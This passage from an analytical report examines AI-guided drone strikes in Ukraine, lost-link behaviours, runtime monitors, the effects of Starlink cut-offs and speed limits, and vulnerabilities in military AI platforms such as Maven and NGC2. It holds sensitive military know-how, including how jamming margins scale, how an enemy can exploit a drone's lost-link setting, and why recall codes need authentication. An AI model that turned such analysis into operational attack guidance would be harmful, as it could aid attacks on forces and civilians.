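Use is nevertheless growing quickly. The ministry and Brave1 say AI-guided strikes rose tenfold during the year. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* also reports the increase, but neither account gives the starting number. The sceptical view in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) is therefore partly out of date. In June of that year, the institute found that neither side was using AI-guided drones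 at scale and that both had turned to fibre-optic cable instead. One Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said crews struggled even to get quadcopters within lock-on range.

Terminal guidance therefore probably produces a gain, but its size is uncertain. A doubling for ordinary crews is more plausible than a fourfold increase. A comparison of guided and unguided drones flown by the same crews against the same kinds of target would settle much of the question, but nobody has published one.

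### What a drone does when contact ends

If the link fails before the drone has locked on to a target, the drone follows its preset lost-link behaviour. Each of the usual settings is dangerous in a different way.

| Behaviour | Purpose | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Saves the vehicle for another attempt | Needs a reliable position; the route can reveal the launch site, and friendly troops may attack the drone |
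| Loiter | Gives the link time to recover | Drains the battery and may keep the drone inside the jammed area |
| Land | Ends the flight under control | An enemy may capture the drone, or its explosives may come down near civilians |
| Continue | Completes the mission | The drone acts on old information and nobody can call it off |
| Self-destruct | Keeps the drone out of enemy hands | A brief dropout destroys a working drone, and the blast occurs wherever it happens to be |

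An adversary who learns how a drone is set to respond to signal loss can trigger that response deliberately. If the drone is set to land, for example, jamming it may let the adversary capture it intact. Ukrainian manufacturers encrypt the software to limit what a captor gains, and VGI-9 requires a PIN before each mission to activate its targeting function.

The drone also needs a rule for how long to wait before it treats the link as lost. In the intercepted Ukrainian video, the signal dropped out several times before the successful lock. If the drone had been set to destroy itself at the first dropout, there would have been no attack. Designers can therefore combine behaviours. A drone might climb to regain a line of sight to its operator, wait for half a minute, then fly home if it has a reliable position fix and land if it does not.

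Losing navigation as well as the link makes most of these options worse. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, attribute an explosion in a Romanian port to electronic warfare that pushed a Ukrainian sea drone off course. At sea, a drone's camera has few landmarks to match, so the drone has fewer other ways to navigate.

### Runtime monitors

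Engineers cannot test complex navigation or tracking software in every situation it will meet. One answer is a runtime monitor, a small separate program that checks the vehicle's behaviour during the mission. If the main software leaves its permitted limits, the monitor hands control to a simple fallback, such as a level turn back towards the centre of the area. Engineers can verify both the monitor and the fallback thoroughly because they are simple.

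The monitor has to act while the fallback still has room to work. For a fixed-wing drone flying straight at the edge of its permitted area, the switch must come at a distance of at least

d = vτ + v²/(g tan φ) + e

where *v* is the speed, *τ* the delay before the turn begins, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *φ* the bank angle and *e* the possible error in position. At 100 km/h, with a half-second delay and a 45-degree bank, the first two terms come to about 93 metres. After one minute of inertial drift, *e* adds 18 metres. After ten minutes it adds 1.8 km, and the monitor would have to turn the drone around almost 2 km before the boundary. In a small area, that leaves nowhere to fly.

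A monitor can check height, speed, elapsed time and battery charge fairly easily. Checking whether the tracker is still following the right object is harder, and matters most in an attack. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A monitor might catch a sudden jump like that by comparing the target's position and size in successive frames, but it would probably miss a tracker sliding gradually from a truck to the building behind it.

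An armed drone also lacks an obviously safe fallback. An airliner can fly level while its crew sorts out a problem, but a drone diving at a target has to climb away or crash somewhere else, and someone has to decide beforehand where it may crash. Running the monitor on its own processor, so that one fault cannot disable both the monitor and the program it checks, adds weight and cost to a module that sells for under $100.

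### Does autonomy defeat jamming?

*Ukraine's newest drones don't need Starlink*, a Euromaidan Press article, argues that once a drone can lock on without a live connection, a $1.5 million jammer "has nothing left to break". The article also says that an operator approves targets for the Hornet, an American-designed drone with onboard targeting. That approval still has to reach the drone, and if jamming blocks it, the drone must either give up the strike or attack without permission.

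Designers have to choose what a drone does if it loses its link after an attack is approved. If the drone needs continuing permission to attack, a jammer can stop it. Terminal guidance instead lets the drone attack unless it receives an order to stop. A jammer then cannot prevent the attack, but for the same reason it can block the commander's attempt to call the attack off.

Eighteen seconds is long enough for the situation to change. A person walking at a normal pace covers about 25 metres in that time, and a car at 50 km/h covers 250. The pilot may also realise after the lock that the vehicle is friendly or a decoy, and be unable to correct the mistake.

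When the video link is lost, the commander also can't see whether the drone hit its target. Suppose each guided drone has a 75 percent chance of hitting. A commander who can see the outcome sends another drone only after a miss, and with a limit of three uses about 1.3 on average. Without the video, the commander has to send all three to be at least 95 percent sure of a hit. A second drone can watch the strike, but its video needs a working link too.

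An order to stop contains so little data that a force could send it slowly enough to get through jamming that blocks flight commands, which would solve part of the recall problem. Sent at ten bits a second across a 10-megahertz band, the order would gain a factor of a million against jamming, compared with 1,000 for ordinary flight commands. In the earlier free-space case, the drone could receive the order until it was about 70 metres from the jammer, but would lose flight commands at 1.7 km. Even a 32-bit code would take more than three seconds to arrive at that rate, and hills or buildings could still block it. The code would also need strong authentication, since an enemy who could forge it could call off every attack.

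Autonomy makes jamming the link much less useful, but the drone then relies more heavily on its camera and onboard model. This gives an adversary something new to attack, with decoys, camouflage or altered images. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, says automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage over*.

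### Limits set before launch

Supporters of terminal guidance can reply that a person has already made the important decision. The pilot picked a particular vehicle, the drone flies a short distance, and the attack ends within seconds. They can add that artillery crews cannot recall a shell either.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that "meaningful human control", a common standard in debates about autonomous weapons, assumes that people manage machines step by step. They prefer a model from mission command, in which a leader sets the intent, the acceptable risk and the limits, then leaves subordinates to carry out the task. On this view, a commander can exercise authority over a weapon by setting its limits beforehand.

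Narrow limits do reduce one danger greatly. If civilian vehicles enter an area at a steady rate, the expected number of new arrivals during an attack is

N = λAT

where *λ* is the number of arrivals per square kilometre per hour, *A* the area and *T* the time. With one arrival per square kilometre per hour, an 18-second attack on a patch 100 metres square gives an *N* of 0.00005. A drone that searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour gives 5, or 100,000 times as many.

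The calculation covers only people who arrive after the decision. It does not help if the pilot chose the wrong target or if the tracker moves to another object. Mission command also depends on trust, and the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues cite ties trust to competence at the assigned task. The natural evidence of a tracker's competence would be its rate of false locks, which manufacturers have not published.

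The reply is therefore convincing for a drone that spends a few seconds homing in on a vehicle its pilot can see, provided the tracker is reliable, but much weaker for long flights. At 150 km/h, a drone needs more than eight hours to reach a target 1,250 km away, a distance that one operator of Ukraine's Lyutyi drone described to CSIS. The Lyutyi's final approach is still mainly manual. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert warned that a drone sent even 200 km by itself could develop an error on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians.

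The reply also doesn't cover weapons that choose their own targets. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War described a Russian drone that reportedly finds, classifies and selects targets without an operator authorising the final strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day in tests. A commander can limit where and for how long such a drone searches, but no person looks at the particular object before the drone hits it.

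## What happened when forces lost a satellite network

A satellite link removes much of a jammer's advantage. The drone's antenna points at the sky, away from most ground jammers, and the operator can sit hundreds of kilometres away. The weakness is that thousands of drones, boats and headquarters then share one network, usually owned by a company or a foreign government.

Four episodes since 2022 give some idea of how losing a satellite network harms a force that depends on it. An enemy broke into the system only in the first, the attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network. The other three still show what a force loses without its link, because the loss is much the same whoever causes it. But they are weaker evidence of what an enemy could achieve, because a provider can cut the link by changing a setting, while an enemy would have to hack, jam or destroy something.

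| Episode | Cause | Duration | How service returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| KA-SAT, February 2022 | Cyber-attack | Weeks for many users | Viasat replaced modems |
| US Navy boats, August 2025 | Worldwide Starlink outage | Almost an hour | The network recovered |
| Russian terminals, from February 2026 | Ukrainian registration list | No end so far | It did not; Russia found partial substitutes |
| Ukrainian drones, from October 2026 | Speed limit of disputed origin | Ten days, then again from about 10 November | Full speed on 24 October; limits over occupied territory remained in early December |

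### The attack on KA-SAT

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers entered the management network of KA-SAT, a communications satellite owned by the American company Viasat. They sent commands that overwrote memory in tens of thousands of modems across Europe. The satellite was undamaged, but those modems could no longer connect to it. In Germany, operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. In May, Western governments blamed Russia for the attack.

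The damage to Ukraine's army is less clear. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber-security official, first described a huge loss of communications, but later said the military effect was limited because the forces relied mainly on landlines and kept the satellite network as a backup.

### Two dozen boats on one network

In August 2025 the US Navy was testing about two dozen uncrewed boats off California when Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, failed worldwide. The boats bobbed in the water and operations stopped for almost an hour, according to a Reuters report in Military Times that draws on internal Navy documents.

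This was a common-cause failure. One fault cut off every boat at once, so adding more boats on the same network would not have reduced the risk.

Navy tests in April 2025 had exposed a different limit. Controlling several boats and flying drones together took so much data that Starlink struggled to hold a solid connection. In its safety report, the Navy blamed "multiple-vehicle load". Suppose each boat sends 5 megabits of video a second and the boats share a capacity of 60 megabits a second. That is enough for 12 boats, but 24 boats would each get only half of what they need. A trial with two boats would not reveal the problem. Short status messages from all 24 would still fit easily, so the fleet could be much larger if only the boats that needed attention sent video.

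Besides Starlink, the same safety report faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. Navy documents also describe intermittent dropouts, with no clear cause, in the weeks before the August outage.

The Navy lost contact with the boats, but the reports do not describe them misreading their surroundings or steering into danger, so this is not evidence that their software was bad. Even a boat with excellent navigation software will stop if it is programmed to wait when it loses its link. Waiting is sensible in a test area but could be fatal in combat. Better AI would have helped only if the Navy had also allowed the boats to continue on their own.

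Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Reuters that Starlink's low cost and wide availability outweigh the risk of an outage. He is probably right about a random one-hour interruption, but the two later episodes lasted longer, and somebody chose when they began.

### How Russian units lost Starlink

SpaceX never officially supplied Starlink to Russia's army. Russian units bought terminals through middlemen and activated them in the names of people in third countries, according to The Insider (2026). Command posts used the terminals to watch live drone video and direct troops. In late 2025 Russian units also began mounting terminals on drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) reports that Starlink extended the range of the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood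 and foam. Its average range had been 30 km, but Russian crews could then use it against traffic on a highway up to 100 km behind the front.

Ukraine and SpaceX responded first with a speed limit, in place by 31 January 2026, that blocked the signal above 90 km/h. This stopped fast drones but left terminals on the ground working. On 2 February Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a registration list. Ukrainian soldiers registered their terminals through Delta, the military's digital map, and SpaceX disconnected every terminal not on the list. On 5 February Fedorov said that Russian terminals no longer worked in Ukraine.

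Russian war bloggers described chaos. One wrote that most command posts were "sitting without feeds", and another that control of the battle had gone back to its 2022 level. A Ukrainian commander, Oleksiy Serdiuk, gave a more specific example, reported by the *Wall Street Journal* and relayed in Attack of the Fanboy's *Russia's battlefield coordination collapses without Starlink, then Ukraine seizes a rare opening*. Russian forces spotted Ukrainian soldiers in a house and hit it with two drones, but no more strikes followed straight away because commanders could not quickly pass the position to other pilots. The sensor and the weapons worked, but the kill chain failed at the step that connects one crew's discovery to other crews' drones.

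Units that went back to radio were easier to overhear, and a Ukrainian specialist said intercepts sometimes revealed troop movements and routes a day in advance. Russian officers also lost a way to supervise their soldiers. Captured soldiers reportedly said their commanders had made them send video of their location to prove they had not deserted.

Ukrainian soldiers had reason to describe Russian forces in disarray, and Russian officials had reason to deny it. Deputy defence minister Alexei Krivoruchko said the cut-off had not affected Russia's drone forces, while the head of military communications claimed that only individual units had used enemy equipment, mainly to mislead the enemy. The Russian bloggers' complaints deserve more weight because their authors support Russia's war and were contradicting their own ministry. The bloggers also agree with the Ukrainian soldiers on the main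 point, that units lost live video and the quick coordination that depended on it.

### How much ground the cut-off explains

Ukrainian troops advanced soon afterwards, but estimates of the ground they retook vary widely. The Insider conservatively reports 49 square kilometres in two sectors, and also calculates more than 200 in less than a week from the Institute for the Study of War's data. Ukrainian media put the total at up to 300, according to The Moscow Times' *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* (2026). The US Defense Intelligence Agency later reported about 400, according to Bloomberg, as cited in Minval Politika's *«Отключили Starlink и фронт посыпался»* (2026). The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and areas. Definitions also differ, and the Ukrainian mapping project DeepState marked the advances as a "grey zone" rather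 than as liberated land.

A fall in combat engagements is also weak evidence that losing Starlink reduced Russian attacks. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. But the average for January and February was about 180 a day, so 1 February was unusually violent, and a fall towards the average was likely with or without Starlink.

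Several other things changed in the same weeks:

- Ukraine had moved large contingents to the south, where the advance took place.
- Ukrainian drones were hitting targets well behind the front. Fedorov credits these strikes as well as the cut-off, and Antena 3's *Serviciile secrete SUA*, reporting on the American assessment, also names drone attacks as a cause.
- Russian troops coordinated through the messaging service Telegram, which Moscow was moving to restrict. Soldiers asked the regulator to leave it alone in the war zone.

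The Telegram problem is hard to separate from the loss of Starlink, because many units had used Starlink to connect to Telegram. If a company could no longer message its neighbours in mid-February, either measure could have been the cause.

The Ukrainian offensive was also connected to the cut-off. Kyiv had requested it, so Ukrainian commanders could prepare attacks to exploit it. Antena 3 dates the fastest gains, 201 square kilometres, to 11–15 February, about ten days after the block began. Russia's loss of communications may have decided whether those attacks succeeded, but the area captured also depended on how many troops Ukraine sent and where.

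Minval Politika also reports that Starlink traffic in Ukraine had fallen by about 75 percent by March. According to the American assessment, thousands of Russian terminals were disconnected, in a country that had about 200,000 terminals altogether. Unless the Russian terminals carried far more than their share of the traffic, most of a fall that large must have come from other terminals, perhaps those of Ukrainians who had not registered, so the figure does not measure Russian use.

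The Defense Intelligence Agency found that the cut-off had weakened Russian forces significantly but temporarily, and that Russia kept its overall advantage in numbers and most other respects. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

### Russia's partial recovery

Russian units first used equipment they already had, such as radios and field telephones. They also laid communication cables, set up short-range wireless systems and used Russian and Chinese satellite services. One mobilised soldier called the Russian satellite internet slow and unjustifiably expensive.

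By about 21 March, seven weeks after the cut-off, Ukrainian troops estimated that Russia had recovered about 60 percent of its earlier coordination capacity. Attack of the Fanboy reports the figure but does not explain how anyone measured it. The estimate is an impression from Russia's enemy, and a single percentage hides large differences between tasks. For example, a cable can reconnect two bunkers within days, but it cannot carry video from a drone 80 km behind Ukrainian lines.

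Drone strikes took longer to recover. In February the Institute for the Study of War expected Russia to need at least half a year to recreate even some of its January results. A Ukrainian spokesman in the south reported fewer first-person-view drone strikes and more glide bombs after the block, so Russia was partly switching to other weapons instead of replacing the satellite link. By October, more than eight months after the cut-off, Russia was steering some drones over the front through its own satellite network, Rassvet, according to *As Starlink Falters for Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying* (Kirichenko, 2026). Analysts described the network as small, slow to launch and partly broken.

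### The speed limit on Ukraine's drones

Ukraine depends on SpaceX even more heavily. Its drones mostly use Starshield, a version of Starlink that SpaceX provides under US government contracts over the same satellites. Ukrainian drones also escaped the speed limits of early 2026 because they had access to Starshield protocols, according to Meduza (2026).

That exemption ended overnight on 13–14 October, when Ukrainian drones began losing their connection above about 160 km/h. Nobody had warned the crews, who discovered the limit during operations. One commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night. The threshold dropped to 60–80 km/h on 15 October and rose again the next day. One Ukrainian corps reported dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds at 110–120 km/h, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026).

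The limit mainly hurt two kinds of fast drone. Troops with stationary terminals and pilots of short-range drones with ordinary radio links hardly noticed it.

Mid-range attack drones, which hit supply lines and air defences 50 to 200 km away, normally fly at about twice the permitted speed. At half speed, a drone spends twice as long within range of Russian guns. If it has an 80 percent chance of surviving at full speed, and the risk per minute stays the same, its chance at half speed is 0.8², or 64 percent. Getting ten drones through then takes about 16 launches instead of 12 or 13. Against stronger defences, where the chance is 50 percent at full speed, it is 25 percent at half speed, and the number of launches doubles from 20 to 40. Actual losses are probably higher, because a slow drone is also easier to hit.

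Ukrainian sources say the terminals on interceptor drones must work at 450 km/h or more to counter Russia's jet-powered Shaheds. An interceptor held to 160 km/h cannot catch one from behind, however good its pilot or software. Before the limit, Ukraine's air force reported stopping about 60 percent of jet-powered drones and more than 90 percent of propeller-driven ones. Comparable figures for the weeks under the limit would help show how much protection Ukraine lost.

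President Trump said on 22 October that the problem was solved, but Ukrainian officials still reported limits the next day. On 24 October the defence ministry said both services worked above 400 km/h, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026).

The recovery lasted less than three weeks. On 12 November President Zelensky announced that a speed limit of 161 km/h (100 mph) had returned along the whole front line and over occupied territory. In the statement, reproduced in Digi24's *Starlink se confruntă din nou cu restricții în Ucraina* (2026), he said some Russian strikes had already got through because interceptors were too slow. By late November service was normal over land that Ukraine controlled. Two military sources told The Kyiv Independent that the limit remained over occupied areas and had led to very heavy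 drone losses and cancelled missions (*Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*).

### Testing the 71 percent figure

*Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that Oko Gora, a Ukrainian open-source project, recorded 71 percent fewer hits on Russian equipment on 14 October than on an average day in the previous month.

The strength of that evidence depends on how many hits the percentage represents. Assuming that hits occur independently, if Oko Gora normally recorded seven a day, a fall to two or fewer would happen by chance on about 3 percent of days. If it normally recorded 31, a fall to nine or fewer would happen by chance on only a few days in a million. Actual counts vary more than this assumption implies, since bad weather or the end of an offensive can ground many drones at once.

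The previous month may also have been unusually busy. Ukraine had recently retaken 277 square kilometres north of Lyman in an offensive called Operation Vivaldi, according to *Starlink helped Ukraine pull off Operation Vivaldi* (Axe, 2026). If the offensive raised the number of strikes, October was compared with an unusually high figure.

Another problem is that open-source counts of hits usually rely on video, which these drones send over the same satellite link that the limit interrupted. A drone that lost its connection and still struck a truck might not be counted. Delays in publishing footage could also distort the count for a single day. These effects would make recorded hits fall more than actual hits.

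Even so, the limit probably did cause a large drop in hits. The drop came on the limit's first day, several units independently reported lost connections, and it is obvious how the limit could reduce hits. Oko Gora's figure is a 71 percent fall rather than a complete halt, although Stefan Korshak of the *Kyiv Post* wrote that the limit shut the mid-range campaign down "effectively at the flip of a switch". If that fall had lasted all ten days, Ukraine would have lost about seven days' worth of recorded hits. The true loss could be higher or lower, because the threshold kept changing and crews adapted.

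The later changes allow a much better test, because the limit came into force, ended and returned, and by late November it applied on only one side of the front. Ukrainian units could compare launches, losses and hits for the same types of drone with and without the limit. Until somebody publishes that comparison, the evidence from November is mainly testimony. In a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint as *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, one pilot described "more work for the same result". Crews said they could sometimes reach 200 km/h and at other times lost the link at low speed. Pilots who want the limit lifted have a reason to stress the damage, though the same report describes a successful attack on an armoured vehicle under the limit.

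### Who ordered the limit

Reuters' sources said the October order came from inside the White House. Two US officials and a Western official said Defense Department leaders received a message that Ukraine's Starshield service needed to be slowed, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. They did not say who made the decision or who carried it out. A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request, but that does not rule out a request from someone else in the White House.

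The *Wall Street Journal* reported instead that Musk ordered the slowdown after discussing it with Trump. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military, WSJ reports*, The Korea Times, 2026). The two accounts could both be true if a White House official asked for the limit and Musk told SpaceX to apply it.

Everyone named has denied responsibility. Musk said the US military or the president decides such limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said his department had issued no directives and pointed to SpaceX's terms of service, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report of a White House order "categorically false", according to Republic World's *Elon Musk Ordered Ukraine's Military Starlink Network Slowdown*. SpaceX told Ukraine's defence ministry that it was imposing no restrictions and blamed a technical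 issue.

A technical fault seems unlikely. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports that Ukraine tested its terminals in European Union countries and found that the connection dropped only on Ukrainian territory. The disconnections began at 100 mph, stopped at the national border and later affected only occupied land. This pattern looks like a deliberate setting, though it is not known who chose it.

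Little had changed by early December. On 1 December a senior NATO official said the alliance still could not establish who was making the decisions, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *NATO confused about what is going on with Starshield in Ukraine* (2026). The next day Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said speed limits remained. Voice of America's Ukrainian service reported that Rubio said Starlink was working as intended and Starshield contracts for Ukraine were not yet final. His statement is hard to reconcile with Kuragina's account that Pentagon contracts already covered about 3,000 Starshield terminals in Ukraine by the end of 2024, though he may have meant a new agreement.

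This uncertainty makes recovery harder to plan than a repair such as replacing a modem or laying a cable, where engineers can estimate the time needed. In October, service returned after protests from US lawmakers and others led Trump to ask Musk to restore it, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s account in Mint. Ukraine's soldiers could do nothing to speed up that process.

Three people told Reuters that Musk ordered SpaceX to cut Starlink coverage around Kherson in late September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were advancing there. Surveillance drones lost their connection, long-range artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed, according to Mint's *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine later took both Beryslav and Kherson, so the cut seems to have delayed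 the operation rather than defeated it.

### Replacing a single provider

Starlink cannot serve as an independent backup for Starshield, because both use the same satellites and the same company runs them. Ukraine's real alternatives each cover part of the work:

- Mobile phone networks reach only some areas, and Russia can jam them more easily.
- Mesh networks need expensive equipment, and their video often arrives late.
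- Eutelsat's OneWeb, a European service, has far fewer satellites and dearer terminals.
- HiSKY, an Israeli provider, also works inside Russia, but specialists have to be present during missions, which limits it to high-value targets.

Europe's planned IRIS² network is not due until 2029. Onboard autonomy can replace a satellite link for part of a flight, but long searches for moving targets still depend heavily on live video.

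Drone makers are adapting their designs to the speed limit. On 1 December Ptashka Drones presented a satellite-controlled attack drone with a top speed of 140 km/h. That is safe at the current threshold, but the drone would have failed on 15 October, when the threshold fell to 60–80 km/h. Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting interceptor, says its ground-launched version is unaffected because its satellite terminals stay on the ground. The company is reconsidering an air-launched version, which would need terminals that work at high speed.

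Switching satellite providers is slow even when another network is available. Many Ukrainian drones are configured for SpaceX's services, and adapting one to a different system often means sending it back to the manufacturer. A unit that loses its link therefore cannot count on switching quickly to another satellite service unless its drones already carry the equipment to use it.

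## Data centres, software platforms and AI suppliers as points of failure

A headquarters can keep every satellite link and still lose the software its staff work with. An enemy can bomb the computers it runs on, an intruder can make the data untrustworthy, and a dispute with a supplier can remove a component that nobody else provides.

### What an AI-enabled headquarters runs on

*Army Modernization* (2026), a report from the US Government Accountability Office, describes the four layers of the Army's new battlefield network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). The transport layer moves data by radio, satellite and other links. The infrastructure layer supplies storage and processors, some in a remote cloud and some that work without one. The data layer gives every application a common source of information and includes AI services that analyse that information. The application layer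 holds the maps and planning tools that soldiers see.

A failure in a lower layer tends to stop everything above it, whereas a broken planning tool usually leaves the map working. The lower layers, transport and infrastructure, also account for 89 percent of the $3.3 billion the Army requested for NGC2 in fiscal year 2026.

The Maven Smart System does a similar job at higher headquarters. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, is the main software integrator. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Computer-vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets in drone and satellite video. A user checks the label, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all on one screen.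 A separate part of the system, a large language model (the type of AI behind chatbots), answers questions in ordinary English and looks for patterns across thousands of detections.

Maven is spreading quickly. Every US regional command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). NATO's version reached full operational capability in June, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October and replaced its manual process for situation reports with a Maven application. An outage could therefore now interrupt routine reporting as well as targeting.

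ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. Merging them improves average availability but makes it more likely that every function fails at once. If a strike needs eight independent old systems, each available 95 percent of the time, the multiplication used for the howitzer strike shows that all eight are available only 66 percent of the time. A single platform that works 99 percent of the time could support the strike far more often. But the old systems would almost never all fail at once, while the new platform's downtime would leave the staff without any of the eight functions for nearly four days a year.

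### Official claims and independent evidence

Terrill reports that defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. CSIS puts the number for the first 24 hours at more than 1,000, ten times what was possible before Maven. These figures don't show how many labels were wrong. If both are accurate, the first day produced about as many strikes as the next three combined. That would be likely if staff had prepared many of the targets before the war, in which case the count exaggerates how many Maven found.

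An assessment of US exercises in 2023 and 2024, quoted by CSIS, provides better evidence. Using Maven, roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a famously efficient targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, but even if the saving were much smaller, a corps that cut its staff to match could not go back to the old method in an outage, because the people who did that work would be gone.

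There is less evidence about Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). It uses AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously. The Department of War's official announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, promises commanders clear options "within seconds" and says the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously. It also promises rigorous testing but gives no results or error rates. Agent Network builds on the same Palantir technology as Maven, so a fault in that technology might disable both.

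### Drone strikes on data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage and loss of power, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). Iran confirmed targeting Amazon's sites, and the Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

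Cloud companies prepare for data centre failures by dividing a region into availability zones, groups of data centres designed so that a failure in one group does not spread to the others. The strikes put two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region offline. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that standard redundancy failed because the damage hit several sites at once.

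The reason is partly spare capacity. If a region has *n* equal zones and has to survive the loss of *k* of them, each zone can normally run at no more than

(n − k) / n

of its capacity. With three zones, surviving one loss means running each at 67 percent or less. Surviving two means 33 percent, so the owner pays for three times the computing that customers use. If the zones were running at 60 percent when two went offline, the third could carry only 56 percent of the work. A company that plans for random faults can reasonably ignore a double loss, but an enemy with several drones can cause one deliberately.

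No military function is publicly known to have failed, but armed forces have good reason to hide such a failure, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none occurred. The US military runs some unclassified software on AWS and did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. The strike figures for Maven are better evidence because they come from the opening days of the same war. If they are roughly right, any military disruption did not stop American targeting.

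The episode was also a weak test of military computing, because Maven's main work runs on classified networks, which damage to a commercial cloud region may not affect. But classified servers also need buildings, electricity and cooling, and an enemy who found the right site could do more damage than Iran did to Amazon.

### Weak access control in the Army's prototype

An intruder may do more harm by leaving the computers running than by shutting them down. The clearest public warning of this concerns an early version of NGC2. Anduril won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies, and said it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

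On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official, signed a memo that called for the Army to treat the system as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, gives the main findings:

- Any authorised user could open all applications and data, regardless of security clearance or need.
- The system kept no log of what users did.
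- It hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security.
- One application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

These weaknesses make each other worse. If a division issues 5,000 devices, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling under enemy control during a campaign, the chance that the enemy gets at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. Losing one device exposes the whole network if each device can open everything, but the damage stays small if each opens only what its owner needs. Without a log, the staff also cannot tell what the intruder read or changed, so they may have to shut the system down or keep using positions and orders that could be false.

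Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said the normal development process had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the process had helped identify weaknesses and "put mitigations in place", as Collins (2025) reports in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*. None of the three disputed that the prototype had the flaws in September. Palantir's answer also leaves out the other companies' applications. Anduril's point about timing is fair, because developers look for such flaws in prototypes so they can repair them before soldiers depend on the product.

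Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the system. Scanning continues while soldiers use the application, and Army Cyber Command has assessed the defences alongside the tests. In recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and quarantined it automatically while investigators checked it. These measures address the complaint about unassessed applications well, but it is less clear how far the Army has fixed access to data and the recording of each user's actions.

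Some fixes create new problems. Automatic quarantine limits an intrusion, but a false alarm can remove a useful application in the middle of a battle, and an enemy who can trigger the alarm can cause this without breaking in any further. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers enter long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves and moving vehicles. They can now log in once, which is much more practical, but a tablet that stays logged in is also more useful to whoever captures it, unless background security checks detect the change of user.

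In July 2026 the Army declared NGC2 ready to spread across the force, although the general whose division tested it called it "functional but not optimized" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). GAO found in August that the Army had neither a detailed fielding schedule nor an estimate of the full cost. For a contested environment, the gap in testing is more serious than the missing schedule and cost estimate. In its evaluation of an exercise in January and February, the Army called the communications links resilient but acknowledged that the exercise had not stressed them to full capacity. It left for future tests how the data layer and the cloud behave when communications are degraded.

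### How the Pentagon lost the model in Maven

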